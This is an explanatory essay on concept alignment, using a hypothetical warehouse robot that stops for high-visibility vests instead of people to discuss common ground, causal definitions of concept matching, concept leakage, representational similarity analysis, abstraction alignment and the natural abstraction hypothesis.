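# Matching human concepts to machine representations in order to predict what autonomous systems will do

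## What it means for people and a machine to share concepts

A machine that learns from examples sorts its inputs into internal categories that nobody specified. People who work with such a machine, or are responsible for it, predict its behaviour using their own categories, such as "pedestrian" or "obstacle". Concept alignment means making the two sets of categories correspond, by changing the machine, people's understanding of it, or both. One reason to do this is that people who know which categories drive a machine's actions should be better able to predict what it will do next.

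In a hypothetical warehouse, a robot carries crates along the aisles. In months of work it has stopped every time somebody stepped into its path, so its operators reasonably believe that it stops for people. But everybody on the floor wears a high-visibility vest, and the neural network that processes the robot's camera images has come to respond to the vests. On an ordinary day, nobody could tell the difference. Then a visitor from the office walks in wearing a grey jacket, and the robot doesn't stop. Later it stops in front of a vest that somebody has left on a hook.

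The operators have the concept *person*. A concept is a category that people use to sort situations and draw conclusions about them, and this one includes the visitor but not the vest on the hook. The network has a representation, which is the numbers inside it that encode the camera image and feed the decision to brake. Some pattern in those numbers rises and falls with the amount of reflective yellow fabric in view. The operators also make a forecast, "it will stop for her", which is separate from both the concept and the representation. A forecast is about behaviour, so they can check it against a log of the robot's stops. The log is little evidence of whether the concept and the representation match, because on most days the forecast comes true for a reason the operators do not have in mind.

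The operators predict what the robot will do using a mental model, which is a person's working picture of how a system behaves and why. Theirs includes the rule "halts for people" and rough ideas about braking distance and what the camera can see. People build mental models from concepts such as "person", but two operators can agree entirely on what a person is and still have different mental models of the robot.

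### How a network arrives at its categories

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, arranged in layers. The camera image enters as a list of numbers that record the brightness of each point in each colour. Each layer multiplies the list it receives, *x*, by a table of weights, *W*, adds a list of numbers called biases, *b*, and applies a fixed rule, *f*, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. The result, *h* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*), is a vector called the layer's activation for that image. The next layer takes *h* as its input, and the last layer's output controls the brakes.

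Engineers choose the number of layers and the rule *f*. Training sets *W* and *b*. A program runs labelled images through the network, measures how far the output is from the label, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. Training includes no instruction to detect vests, but if every training image with a person also contains a vest, weights that detect vests score as well as weights that detect people. Vests may well be easier to detect, because they have one colour, one material, and much the same shape from any side.

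Nor does the finished network contain a cell marked "vest" for an inspector to find. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, point out that neural networks form distributed representations, which researchers have found hard to map onto concepts that people understand. In a distributed representation a category shows up as a pattern across many numbers, and each number takes part in many patterns. (Rane and colleagues apply the word "representation" to the learned weights and biases. Those stay put once training ends, whereas activations change with every image, so work that tries to read what a network makes of a particular scene usually looks at activations.)

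Two of the cases that Rane and colleagues collect show different ways a machine's categories can fail to match people's. In one, an image classifier learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow behind the animals, the same kind of mismatch as the vest robot's. In the other, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. On their account, which relies on a news report of the federal findings, the car had no concept of somebody crossing a street away from a crosswalk. An operator who said "it stops for pedestrians" would have been including people for whom the car had no category.

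### Common ground between people

People can predict one another without direct access to each other's thoughts, and the best-known account of how they do it is a theory of conversation. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker introduced the term "common ground" in that theory, and the psychologist Herbert Clark developed it into an account of how people do things together. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) defines common ground as whatever the members of a group know, believe, perceive or assume and also take themselves to have in common.

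Suppose Ken and Maggy agree to meet at the British Museum at noon. For the expectation to be shared, each must expect to be there, believe that both expect it, and believe that they share this belief too. This condition can be written as a list (each knows, each knows that each knows, and so on), but the list never ends, and its first four lines already expand into 30 propositions for two people. The philosopher David Lewis offered a finite version, in which Ken and Maggy need a shared basis, here their spoken agreement. Both know that the agreement took place, and it indicates to each of them what the plan is and that the other knows of the agreement.

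People have to maintain common ground of this sort, a process that Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call grounding. They divide each contribution to a conversation into a presentation and an acceptance. One speaker presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. In one recorded exchange they analyse, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?" and answers no only after he says "yeah". By repeating his words, she shows him that she has heard them but is unsure what he means.

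Clark and Brennan argue that speakers look for positive evidence that they have been understood, such as a nod or an "uh huh", a reply that fits, or unbroken attention. An absence of complaints is not enough. Speakers stop looking once both they and the listener believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. The higher the stakes, the stronger the evidence they need. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan gives the example of a man who hates being stood up in public and so wants stronger evidence that an appointment holds.

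*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) extends Clark's account from conversation to surgical teams, relay runners and drivers in traffic. Team members have to be able to predict each other, and Klein and colleagues consider common ground perhaps the most important basis for doing so. They add that whoever joins a joint activity takes on an obligation, usually without saying so, to watch for places where common ground has broken down and help repair them.

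Researchers disagree about how far people track what they have in common with others, as opposed to what they themselves know. *Unconfounding Common Ground*, a paper in the journal *Discourse Processes*, objects that many experiments on the subject support a simpler theory contained within the theory of common ground. It proposes that, to isolate common ground, an experiment must hold the information constant and vary only whether the parties have it in common.

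### What a neural network lacks as a partner

If the warehouse robot takes the place of the woman with no car, its half of the mutual belief is hard to identify. Its network turns images into braking commands, and that task doesn't require it to represent what the operators believe, so nothing in the network obviously counts as a belief about them.

The operators seem to receive positive evidence. When somebody steps out, the robot stops, as it would if it had the concept *person*, but a robot that only detects vests would also stop for someone wearing one. Between two people, inferring a shared concept from a fitting response is usually safe, and Klein and colleagues allow that it is reasonable in many settings to assume others see events as we do. There is much less support for that assumption when the other party is a machine. In *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming*, Wray,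 Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik (2022) apply Clark's framework to military teams of people and software agents. They name differences in perception as one of two main obstacles, along with having little common ground to begin with. They base this ranking on long experience of building such systems, consultation with other specialists and procurement documents rather than on an experiment.

Repair works least well of all. The woman could ask "have a car?" because she noticed that something was unclear. When the visitor in the grey jacket crosses the aisle, the vest detector does not flag a problem, so the operators get no query to answer.

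Conversational systems are a harder case because they can respond with "uh huh" and ask what someone meant. The OECS entry still classes artificial agents as nonstandard partners. A chatbot has no life history on which to build personal common ground, and it has no profession, town or faith from which people could infer what it is likely to know. According to the entry, people cope by pretending that the chatbot is a real agent of an unusual kind.

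Rane and colleagues raise a deeper doubt using a thought experiment from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part", or a momentary stage in a rabbit's existence, and everything the linguist observes fits all three. Fluent English from a system such as ChatGPT therefore doesn't establish what its words refer to. The operators watching their robot halt are in the linguist's position, but they haven't noticed that there is anything to translate.

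### From shared concepts to better forecasts

The case for matching concepts in order to predict a machine runs in four steps.

1. People forecast what a system will do by placing the situation under a concept and asking what the system does in situations of that kind.
2. The system acts on its own representation of the situation, whatever concept the person has applied.
3. Where the concept and the representation sort situations differently, and the difference affects behaviour, the forecast is wrong.
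4. Bringing the two into correspondence should therefore make forecasts more accurate.

A network necessarily acts on its representation, because the camera image can affect the brakes only through the network's activations. Experiments are needed to find out which features of the scene those activations track, and they have to be done separately for each network.

How people forecast is a question for psychology. They surely do it partly by sorting situations into concepts, but an operator may also go by what the robot did at the same corner yesterday, or by what he would do if he were driving. If the rest of the account is right, forecasts fail almost by definition where the person and the machine sort situations differently. Only observation can show how often such situations come up. In a warehouse with a strict rule on vests, they might almost never come up, and the operators' mistake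 would have no consequences until the rule lapsed.

The conclusion is also an empirical claim, and it can fail even if everything before it holds. An operator has to know about the correspondence, remember it at the right moment and work out what it implies. The robot's behaviour may depend on its load or speed, which a well-matched concept of *person* does not cover. Or the network may contain a good pattern for people that has no influence on the brakes. The only way to find out whether the matching helped is to compare people's forecasts with what the system then does.

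The argument also does not establish whether the robot's concept or the operators' should change. Engineers could retrain the robot on images of people in all sorts of clothes, or a supervisor could tell the operators that the robot stops for vests. Telling them would make the operators' forecasts correct, but the visitor in the grey jacket would be in as much danger as before unless somebody acted on the forecast and gave her a vest.

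Much of Clark's theory is not needed to predict the robot. The operators need to know what it responds to, but the robot does not need to represent that they know this. Mutual belief matters again when the machine must also predict what people will do, as in the teams that Klein and colleagues describe.

Clark's idea of understanding well enough for a purpose does survive. Blaha, Abrams and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Is a Process*, hold that for any collaborative task a machine must divide up its input in a way that maps "reasonably well" onto how a person divides the same input, at least within the machine's domain. Researchers have tried to make "reasonably well" precise with formal definitions of correspondence.

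A machine that shares concepts with people has to handle concepts that shift. In *Human-AI Common Ground for Training and Operations*, Lynn, Latiff and colleagues (2024) contrast the fixed classes of most AI systems with the concepts people assemble on the spot from their goals and the context. For example, what counts as "near" a target for a drone depends on the range of its sensor. Most of the team work for a company, Charles River Analytics, and the paper presents their own design for supplying what they find missing, so they may overstate the contrast a little. Still, the difficulty is real. A robot should treat a shop mannequin on a trolley as a person when deciding whether to brake, but not when counting people in a fire drill.

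### The names of the field, and whether concepts come before values

"Common-ground learning" is a fair description of this work, but it is not the name of an established field. The words do appear in the name of one project, COGLE, short for "Common Ground Learning and Explanation". In July 2017, the research company PARC announced that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had selected it to build COGLE (Printed Electronics Now, 2017). PARC planned to establish common ground between people's concepts and what a machine had learned, so that people could understand and predict an autonomous system. It chose an uncrewed aircraft as its test bed, according to Intelligence Community News' *PARC to develop Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) science for DARPA*. *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) describes a user study from the project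 in which explanations shown after a decision did little to teach people to judge for themselves which of two drones suited a mission better.

Other literature uses three names for this work. Concept alignment is the broadest. Representational alignment compares the geometry of two representations, for instance whether things close together in one are also close together in the other. Rane and colleagues warn that a good score on this comparison does not guarantee that a model uses human concepts as humans do. Mental-model alignment tries to adjust the operator's mental picture of the system to match the system.

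Rane and colleagues make the most ambitious claim for the subject. Most discussion of AI alignment concerns values, or how to build systems that act as people think they should, but they argue that concepts have to come first. The warehouse example shows why one might think so. "Never hit a person" states a value nobody objects to, but it still fails because the brakes respond to vests rather than people. Their own illustrations come from disagreements among people. An Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist misunderstand each other because they mean different things by "motion". A small child who thinks the taller glass holds more juice will have trouble agreeing with an adult on a fair share. They also observe that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of adjusting a model using people's rankings of its outputs, operates on behaviour, and that nobody knows exactly how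 it affects the underlying concepts.

*Concept Alignment* is a position paper and reports no experiment. Its examples support a weaker claim better than the one it makes. An adult who knows how small children judge quantity can predict with some confidence which glass of juice a child will reach for without sharing the child's concept. The adult only needs to know what that concept is. Rane and colleagues also grant that people hold different notions of love or democracy and come to a clearer understanding by talking, which suggests that concepts and values can be worked out together. Their proposed order, concepts before values, is harder to avoid with a machine that cannot take part in the conversation, such as the vest detector.

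## How a match between human and machine concepts is defined and measured

Whether the warehouse robot has the concept *person* depends on what counts as having it. An engineer might look for a number in the network that changes only when people come and go. She might instead check whether the network treats two scenes as alike when people would, or whether it makes the same mistakes a person would. A network can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

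### A definition based on intervention

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives a causal definition of a match between human and machine concepts. In its model, generative factors in the world, *G*, such as where people stand, what they wear and how bright the lamps are, cause an image to look as it does. The machine turns the image into a representation, *M*, and a person turns the same image into a vocabulary of concepts, *H*.

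A person's concepts need not be the factors that produced the image. Few shoppers know about the biological processes that make an apple look ripe, but they can judge ripeness using the concept "red". Vocabularies also differ between people, so a representation matches the concepts of a particular person. For example, the word "intraepithelial" may be essential when explaining a diagnosis to a doctor but meaningless to the patient.

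Marconato and colleagues treat a match as the ability to transfer names. Suppose the engineer can change one of her concepts at a time and watch the machine's numbers. She makes a person appear in the aisle while keeping everything else the same. If she can see which number changes, and how, she can label it "person". Such a change is an intervention, which sets a variable to a value regardless of its usual causes. The robot's log cannot replace these interventions, because people and vests nearly always appear in it together.

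Formally, each machine number *M*ⱼ that people are supposed to understand must depend on a single human concept *H*ᵢ:

*M*ⱼ = *μ*ⱼ(*H*ᵢ, *N*ⱼ)

Here *μ*ⱼ is the function that links the two, and *N*ⱼ is independent random noise. The definition sets two conditions.

- **No mixing.** As long as *H*ᵢ stays fixed, *M*ⱼ must not change even when somebody forces the other factors to change. Every concept that the machine is meant to communicate also needs at least one number of its own.
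- **One direction.** As *H*ᵢ increases, the average of *M*ⱼ over the noise must always rise or always fall.

The vest detector fails the first condition for *person*. If the engineer puts a vest on the visitor standing in the aisle and then takes it off, the number jumps even though *person* stays the same. The same number may well match *vest*, which is also one of the operators' concepts. In that case, the operators have mislabeled a number they could have understood, and the network has no number for *person*.

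Machine-learning researchers call a representation disentangled if each of its numbers carries information about at most one factor, and they have often linked this property to interpretability. Marconato and colleagues prove that disentanglement is equivalent to the first condition and argue that it is not enough. For example, a number could depend only on the distance to the nearest person but take the values 0.7 at one metre, 0.1 at two, 0.9 at three and 0.2 at four. This number is disentangled, but an operator who sees it drop cannot tell whether the person is approaching or leaving. The second condition excludes such scrambled values but allows changes of scale and smooth curves. It also allows duplicates, such as the same temperature recorded in both Celsius and Fahrenheit.

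Some concepts match only as a group. A person might describe a crate's position by how far ahead and how far to the left it is, while the machine uses an angle and a distance. Neither machine number corresponds to either human one, but the two pairs hold the same information. The definition then allows mixing within a block of related concepts, if the person can work out how the machine's block will change. This would be much harder with a block that combined the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky. Which blocks people can follow is a psychological question that Marconato and colleagues leave to user studies.

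They recommend measuring the two conditions separately. For the first, an engineer fixes one concept, sets the other factors to many different values and records how much the machine's number changes. For the second, she checks with a rank correlation whether larger changes in the concept go with larger changes in the representation. Both procedures assume that she can change one concept without changing the others. Marconato and colleagues found no existing measure suited to concepts that influence one another, as many ordinary human concepts do.

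### Information that a concept's name leaves out

A number that tracks its concept closely can also contain information about other things, which is called concept leakage. Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of a white shape on a black background. Engineers train a network to report the shape and its size, using correct labels for both and pictures in which the shape is always in the centre. They then freeze the network, move the shapes around, and train a second program to tell from the "shape" and "size" numbers alone whether each shape is nearer the top right corner or the bottom left. Neither concept has anything to do with position, so the second program should do no better than chance, but it does better when leakage occurs.

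Leakage, Λ, is the average log-likelihood that the best possible predictor reaches using the concept numbers, minus what the best predictor reaches without them. Log-likelihood scores how much probability a predictor gave to the answers that turned out to be right. Λ is zero if the numbers are useless for the task. Marconato and colleagues prove that a representation that meets their conditions has zero leakage.

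They also argue the converse, that zero leakage shows the numbers to be free of outside information. This appears to be a mistake, because the argument reverses the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory. In this set-up the theorem implies that the concept numbers hold at least as much information about the outside factors as about the label, so they may hold plenty that doesn't help predict the label. Zero leakage on one label therefore rules out only outside information that helps predict that label. For example, the robot's "person" number might encode the time of day through the light from the windows, and a leakage test about position would never detect it.

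Marconato and colleagues attribute leakage to a failure to separate a concept from factors outside it. This failure can occur on familiar images as well as new ones. It also occurs in systems built to make decisions through named concepts, even when every concept has labels. Other researchers had attributed leakage to the use of continuous numbers for yes-or-no concepts, since a value such as 0.83 can carry more information than "yes".

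### Labels with the opposite meaning

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines interpretability in a way that comes close to successful prediction. Under this definition, a machine's function is interpretable to a user if she gets the same answer by translating the machine's output into her own terms as by translating the input and working out the answer herself. In symbols, *τ*(*m*(*x*)) = *h*(*τ*(*x*)) for every input *x*, where *m* is the machine's function, *h* is the user's reasoning and *τ* is the translation.

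Nobody can check this for every input. A black-and-white picture of ten by ten dots has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about a million trillion trillion. Barbiero and colleagues propose checking combinations of concepts instead. If the output depends on only five yes-or-no concepts, there are 32 combinations to check. This smaller check is enough only if the concepts capture everything that affects the output. If the robot also brakes differently under a heavy load, we learn little from checking 32 combinations that leave out the load.

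Even a translation that passes can attach the wrong words. Barbiero and colleagues describe a network that classifies whether a pictured digit is even. Its internal concepts are labelled *nulla* (Latin for nought) and *unum* (one), and its output is *par* (even). The labels are the wrong way round, so when the picture shows a zero, the network switches *unum* on and *nulla* off, and outputs *par*. If a translation turns *unum* into "zero", *nulla* into "one" and *par* into "even", the user reads "zero" and infers "even", which agrees with the translated output.

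A user who has this translation table will forecast correctly. Someone who knows Latin and assumes the labels have their usual meanings will read *unum* as "one", expect an odd number, and be wrong about the zero. Barbiero and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut. It arises when several assignments of concepts fit the data equally well, so training does not favour the intended one. To correct it, they use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a human concept from a network's activations, to find which internal concept matches each English word, and then change the labels.

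The conditions of Marconato and colleagues also allow the swap. If the only digits are zeros and ones, *unum* falls exactly when "one" rises, and the second condition accepts a number that always falls as the concept rises. An engineer who turned the knob for "one" would notice the reversal at once, but somebody who attached the labels without this check could miss it.

Some swapped labels could go unnoticed for years. Suppose the robot brakes for both people and forklifts, but the number that represents people is labeled "forklift" and the number that represents forklifts is labeled "person". Every forecast of braking is still correct, because the robot brakes for both. Then the warehouse adds a rule that the robot should sound its horn at forklifts. An engineer connects the horn to the number labeled "forklift", and the robot starts sounding it at people.

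### Comparing what each side treats as similar

Another approach compares patterns of similarity without using names. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) surveys this work across cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning. A widely used method, representational similarity analysis, works as follows.

1. Choose *n* stimuli, such as photographs, and present the same ones to both systems.
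2. Record how each system responds to each stimulus. For a network this could be one layer's activations, and for people it could be brain activity or judgements of similarity.
3. Within each system, compute how dissimilar the responses to every two stimuli are, for example as one minus the correlation between them. The results fill a square table, the representational dissimilarity matrix.
4. Keep the half of the table above the diagonal. The other half repeats it, and the diagonal only compares each stimulus with itself. This leaves *n*(*n* − 1)/2 numbers for each system.
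5. Calculate the correlation between the two lists. Many researchers use Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the numbers.

The method does not require anyone to match one system's parts to the other's. In 2008, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues used it to compare brain activity recorded with electrodes in monkeys and with a scanner in people. The raw data had no common units, but each set yielded a table of dissimilarities for the same pictures.

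A worked example can use four scenes from the warehouse: a worker in a vest, the visitor in her grey jacket, a vest on a hook, and a crate. These make six pairs, which are ranked in the table below from 1 (most similar) to 6 (least similar).

| Pair | People's rank | Machine's rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker and visitor | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Worker and hanging vest | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hanging vest and crate | 3 | 3 | 0 |
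| Worker and crate | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Visitor and hanging vest | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Visitor and crate | 6 | 5 | 1 |

With no ties, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6*S*/(*m*(*m*² − 1)), where *S* is the sum of the squared differences in rank and *m* is the number of pairs. Here *S* is 4 and *m* is 6, so the correlation is 1 − 24/210, or about 0.89. A perfect match would score 1, and most people would call 0.89 a close match.

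Suppose the robot brakes for any scene close enough to its stored example of a hazard, the worker in the vest, and the cut-off falls between its closest pair and its second closest. It brakes for the hanging vest and drives toward the visitor. A second machine might rank the six pairs 1, 2, 4, 3, 6, 5. Its squared differences also add up to 4, so its correlation is also 0.89. With the cut-off in the same place, however, this machine brakes for the visitor and drives past the vest. The correlation counts every swap of neighbouring ranks equally, but only a swap between the first and second ranks changes when the machine brakes.

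A larger set of pictures would make the score more stable but would not fix this problem. Sucholutsky and colleagues point out that similarity measures generally give more weight to large differences between representations than to small ones. A network may represent two signals equally well and use them equally often, even though one changes its activations far less. If that weaker signal represents people, it will barely affect a comparison of distances.

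Different measures can disagree about whether two systems match. In an example from the same survey, one system devotes 99% of its neurons to signal A and 1% to signal B, and another does the reverse. Representational similarity analysis would rate them as very dissimilar. Linear regression, which tests whether one system's responses can be calculated from the other's, would rate them as identical. Regression can also be too flexible, so that the match comes from the fitting rather than from the systems themselves. Sucholutsky and colleagues advise using several measures and checking whether they support the same conclusion.

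The choice of stimuli also limits the conclusion. In ordinary photographs, shape and texture are so closely correlated that a network that relies on texture can appear to match a person who relies on shape. The warehouse's own footage would make it similarly hard to tell whether a network detects people or vests. Sucholutsky and colleagues recommend combining natural images with controlled ones that separate such features, and describe work that searches for "controversial" stimuli, on which two systems differ most.

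### Comparing confusions with a human taxonomy

A classifier's uncertainty also gives evidence about its categories. In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) assume that a model confuses things it represents as similar, and they compare its confusions with an existing human taxonomy. This taxonomy, which they call a human abstraction graph, links specific concepts to more general ones, such as *oak* to *tree*, and contains no loops.

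In the first case study, the graph comes from CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs with 100 classes in 20 groups. For each photograph, the classifier produces a probability for every class. A program enters these at the bottom of the graph and works upwards, adding the values of each concept's children to its own. If the classifier gives 0.6 to oak, 0.2 to maple and 0.2 to willow, *tree* receives 1.0, so the classifier is uncertain about the species but not about whether the photograph shows a tree. If it gives 0.6 to elephant, 0.2 to mushroom and 0.2 to a class from a third group, the probability is still split between three groups at the higher level.

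Boggust and colleagues measure this difference with abstraction match, which is based on entropy, −Σ *v* log *v*. Entropy grows as probability spreads over more options. Both photographs start with an entropy of 1.37 bits. One level up, the tree photograph's entropy falls to zero, while the other's stays at 1.37. Abstraction match is the drop in entropy between the two levels, averaged over many images, so the tree photograph contributes 1.37 to the average and the other contributes zero.

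Two further measures are concept co-confusion and subgraph preference. Concept co-confusion identifies pairs of concepts between which a model often divides its probability. An even division counts most. Values of 0.4 and 0.6 contribute 97% of the maximum, while values of 0.9 and 0.1 contribute 47%. Subgraph preference is the share of cases in which the highest value in one part of the graph exceeds the highest value in another.

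They applied the method to a small image classifier that was right on 67.7% of the test photographs. The classifier concentrated its probability on a single class or group for nearly half of the photographs, which accounted for only 18% of its errors. It spread its probability over at least four unrelated concepts for almost a quarter of the photographs, which accounted for half of its errors. So most of its mistakes were not confusions between similar classes, such as oak and maple. Its treatment of people seemed to match human concepts more closely, since moving up to the group *people* removed 74% of its uncertainty about babies, boys, girls, men and women.

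A poor match can also come from the taxonomy. The classifier confused sharks with whales and dolphins, which the graph puts in a different group because sharks are fish. The animals look alike at 32 by 32 pixels, and many people would make the same error. The dataset also splits vehicles into two groups only because every group must have exactly five classes. A written taxonomy is a proxy for what people collectively know, and the operator of a particular machine may group things differently.

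The second case study tested five older language models, all versions of BERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2. The models completed sentences about where a place is or what a person does for a living. An existing benchmark compares one specific answer with one general answer, such as "Alberta" with "Canada", and on it the larger BERT model preferred the specific answer for 42% of locations. Boggust and colleagues then used WordNet, a large database of how English words relate, to compare every answer at least as specific as the right one with every more general answer. The figure rose to 97%. They conclude that the older test was too narrow. Part of the increase may come from the size of the sets, though, because the measure takes the highest value in each set and a larger set is more likely to contain a high value.

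Three language-model researchers who tried the tool found unexpected confusions, such as between lawyers and painters. In another case, a model had spread its probability over several kinds of artist when the right answer was "composer". One of the researchers suggested that the model could then answer with the most specific concept that passes a confidence threshold, in this case "artist". In a third study, medical coders and managers of disease codes used the method on hospital records, without any model, and found that diagnoses did not always follow the World Health Organization's classification.

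Abstraction match is calculated from a model's uncertainty, so it can miss confident errors. If the vest detector gives "empty aisle" a probability of 0.99 as the visitor walks in, its entropy is close to zero at every level, just as it would be if the aisle were empty, and its most dangerous error would contribute almost nothing to the score.

### What each kind of match allows people to infer

If an operator learns that the robot's similarities resemble her own, she can expect it to group most scenes roughly as she does, provided that they are like the scenes in the test. This might help her guess which unfamiliar objects it will treat alike. The resemblance doesn't let her tell from the network's numbers whether the robot has detected a person, and, as the two machines with a score of 0.89 show, it may not be enough to predict what the robot will do about one.

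When the numbers in a representation have the same meaning as the engineer's concepts, in the sense of Marconato and colleagues, she can read them, and she needs fewer labelled examples to work out which number matches which concept. If the representation scrambles her concepts, she might need up to 2^*ℓ* examples, even in an idealised case with *ℓ* yes-or-no concepts. If it meets their conditions, the number of examples grows only in proportion to *ℓ*, because changing each concept once reveals its match. For ten concepts, she would need about ten examples instead of about a thousand. But a number she can read may have no influence on the brakes. Marconato and colleagues therefore distinguish alignment from faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation names what actually caused the output, since an explanation can use concepts that everybody understands and still misdescribe the network.

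Errors help an operator forecast a machine's behaviour, but they are weak evidence about its internal workings, because systems with very different representations can behave identically. Sucholutsky and colleagues compare quicksort and bubblesort, two sorting programs that produce identical lists by quite different methods. If two systems behave differently, however, they must differ somewhere in their representations or in how they use them. Comparing errors image by image is more informative than comparing totals, since two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time may fail on entirely different images. If a machine and a person regularly fail on the same images, the person's first impression becomes a fair forecast of the machine's answer, at least while the images remain of the same kind.

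To show that a concept plays the same role in causing behaviour, the engineer has to intervene inside the network, for example by raising the "person" number while the aisle is empty and checking whether the robot brakes. Similarity scores and tables of confusions don't include this step. Causal abstraction is the formal version of this test. It requires that changes to a person's concepts and the corresponding changes inside the machine have corresponding effects.

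Marconato and colleagues give an example in which a machine's concepts match a person's but have different causal roles. A person knows that heating a piece of metal changes its colour. The machine has one number that tracks temperature and another that tracks colour, and both meet the conditions of the definition. When the metal heats up, both numbers change because the camera records the glow. When an engineer raises the temperature number directly, the colour number stays the same because nothing inside the machine connects them. Someone who reasoned about the machine as they do about metal would correctly predict how the numbers respond to changes in the world, but would be wrong about the effect of editing the machine.

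Marconato and colleagues hold that a partial match can be useful. For example, someone who wants to follow how a machine sorts ripe apples from unripe ones needs the machine's concept of "red" to match her own, but the match doesn't have to extend to "blue".

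## Whether learning systems arrive at human concepts unaided

The vest detector learned from one kind of picture, for one purpose. A system that learns from far more of the world, for many purposes, might arrive at something close to *person* without help, because people wear all sorts of clothes and *vest* would soon stop being a good substitute. If learning generally works this way, an operator only has to find the concepts she and the machine already share; otherwise, somebody has to build a correspondence between human concepts and the machine's for each system.

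### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, defends the optimistic answer under the name of the natural abstraction hypothesis. It has three parts.

1. The world allows summaries. Most of the detail in a physical system makes no difference to things far away from it, so a short description captures nearly everything that does.
2. People's ordinary concepts are these summaries.
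3. Learners of many different designs come to use roughly the same ones.

A tank of gas contains a huge number of molecules, each with its own position and speed. Somebody across the room who wants to know whether the tank is safe to touch needs only one number, the temperature. A learner with unlimited memory could track every molecule instead, but real learners have limited memory, and according to the hypothesis this limit pushes very different systems towards the same summaries.

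Some of these claims could be true while others are false. For instance, machines might converge on good summaries of the world that people don't use. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's programme, also separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from his particular mathematical account of what those abstractions are, so evidence for convergence doesn't necessarily support the mathematics.

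In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth and David Lorell point out that a child often needs only a handful of examples, sometimes one, to learn a word. Pictures made of a million black or white dots can be sorted into two groups in 2^(2^1,000,000) ways, far too many for a child to single out the right one from examples alone, so the child must have a short list of candidates before hearing the word.

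It is less clear where the short list of concepts comes from. *Natural* abstractions would come from the world, but *Abstraction and the Origin of General Ideas*, a philosophy paper, argues that at least some general representations must be innate and that abstraction builds on them. If so, children agree partly because they are born with the same representations, and a machine without them could learn different concepts from the same world. Fast word learning is therefore good evidence that people share concepts with each other, but much weaker evidence that a machine would share them.

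People do not share all of their concepts either. According to *Convergence of abstractions*, an online research note, people tend to have "cat" and "pain" in common but can disagree over whether a colour is blue or green, or over what counts as freedom. A commenter on Wentworth's *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* argues that languages, cultures and even academic fields differ in their abstractions, although human brains resemble each other far more closely than any machine is likely to resemble a brain.

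### A theorem about translation

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one learner's concept must be recoverable from another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each model contains a latent variable, meaning something that the model uses to explain the observations but that nobody observes directly. Alice's latent, Λ, is natural if it meets two conditions. Mediation requires that Λ account for the whole connection between the observations:

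*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ)

Anyone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one observation by looking at the other. Redundancy requires that either observation be enough to work out Λ:

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

Suppose two cameras photograph the same empty aisle at the same moment. The lamps are either on or off, and each camera's sensor adds its own random speckle. Whether the lamps are on is a natural latent because an observer can learn it from either picture (redundancy) and, once they know it, can learn nothing about one picture from the speckle in the other (mediation). The whole first picture would satisfy mediation but not redundancy, because its speckle can't be reconstructed from the second. The fact that both pictures show an aisle would be redundant, but it would fail mediation because it doesn't explain why both are bright or both are dark.

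By the theorem, if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob uses that also satisfies mediation. Bob might use the current in the lighting circuit, for example, which determines whether the lamps are on. His latent must account for everything that one picture reveals about the other, and both pictures show whether the lamps are on, so his latent must contain that information. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only a natural latent has this guarantee. Bob could use either raw picture as his latent, and Alice's latent can be a function of each picture only if it meets the redundancy condition.

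The result still holds approximately when there are small errors. In one example, Carol initially considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. Unless the coin is close to fair, the two batches nearly always favour the same side, so knowing one batch's result leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the other's (a fair toss has one bit of uncertainty). The theorem implies that somebody who knows the coin's exact bias has at most twice that uncertainty about Carol's result, or about 0.12 bits.

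The assumptions are demanding. Alice and Bob must assign the same probability to everything they might see in *X*₁ and *X*₂, and they must divide the world into the same two observations. A natural latent must also exist, and Wentworth and Lorell accept that often none does. An exact natural latent requires a fact that can be determined with certainty from either observation alone and that explains everything else the two have in common.

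The theorem gives an operator only a weak guarantee, that the information is present in the machine. Bob may use a raw picture as his latent, so a machine that merely stored the pixels would satisfy the theorem, and "the lamps are on" would be a function of what it stored. The definition of Marconato and colleagues also requires some number in the machine to rise and fall with the concept, which the theorem does not establish. If Bob's latent is natural too, each latent can be calculated from the other, which is much closer to sharing a concept. The theorem may not apply to the warehouse robot at all, because a network that learns only when to brake does not need to model how two pictures are connected.

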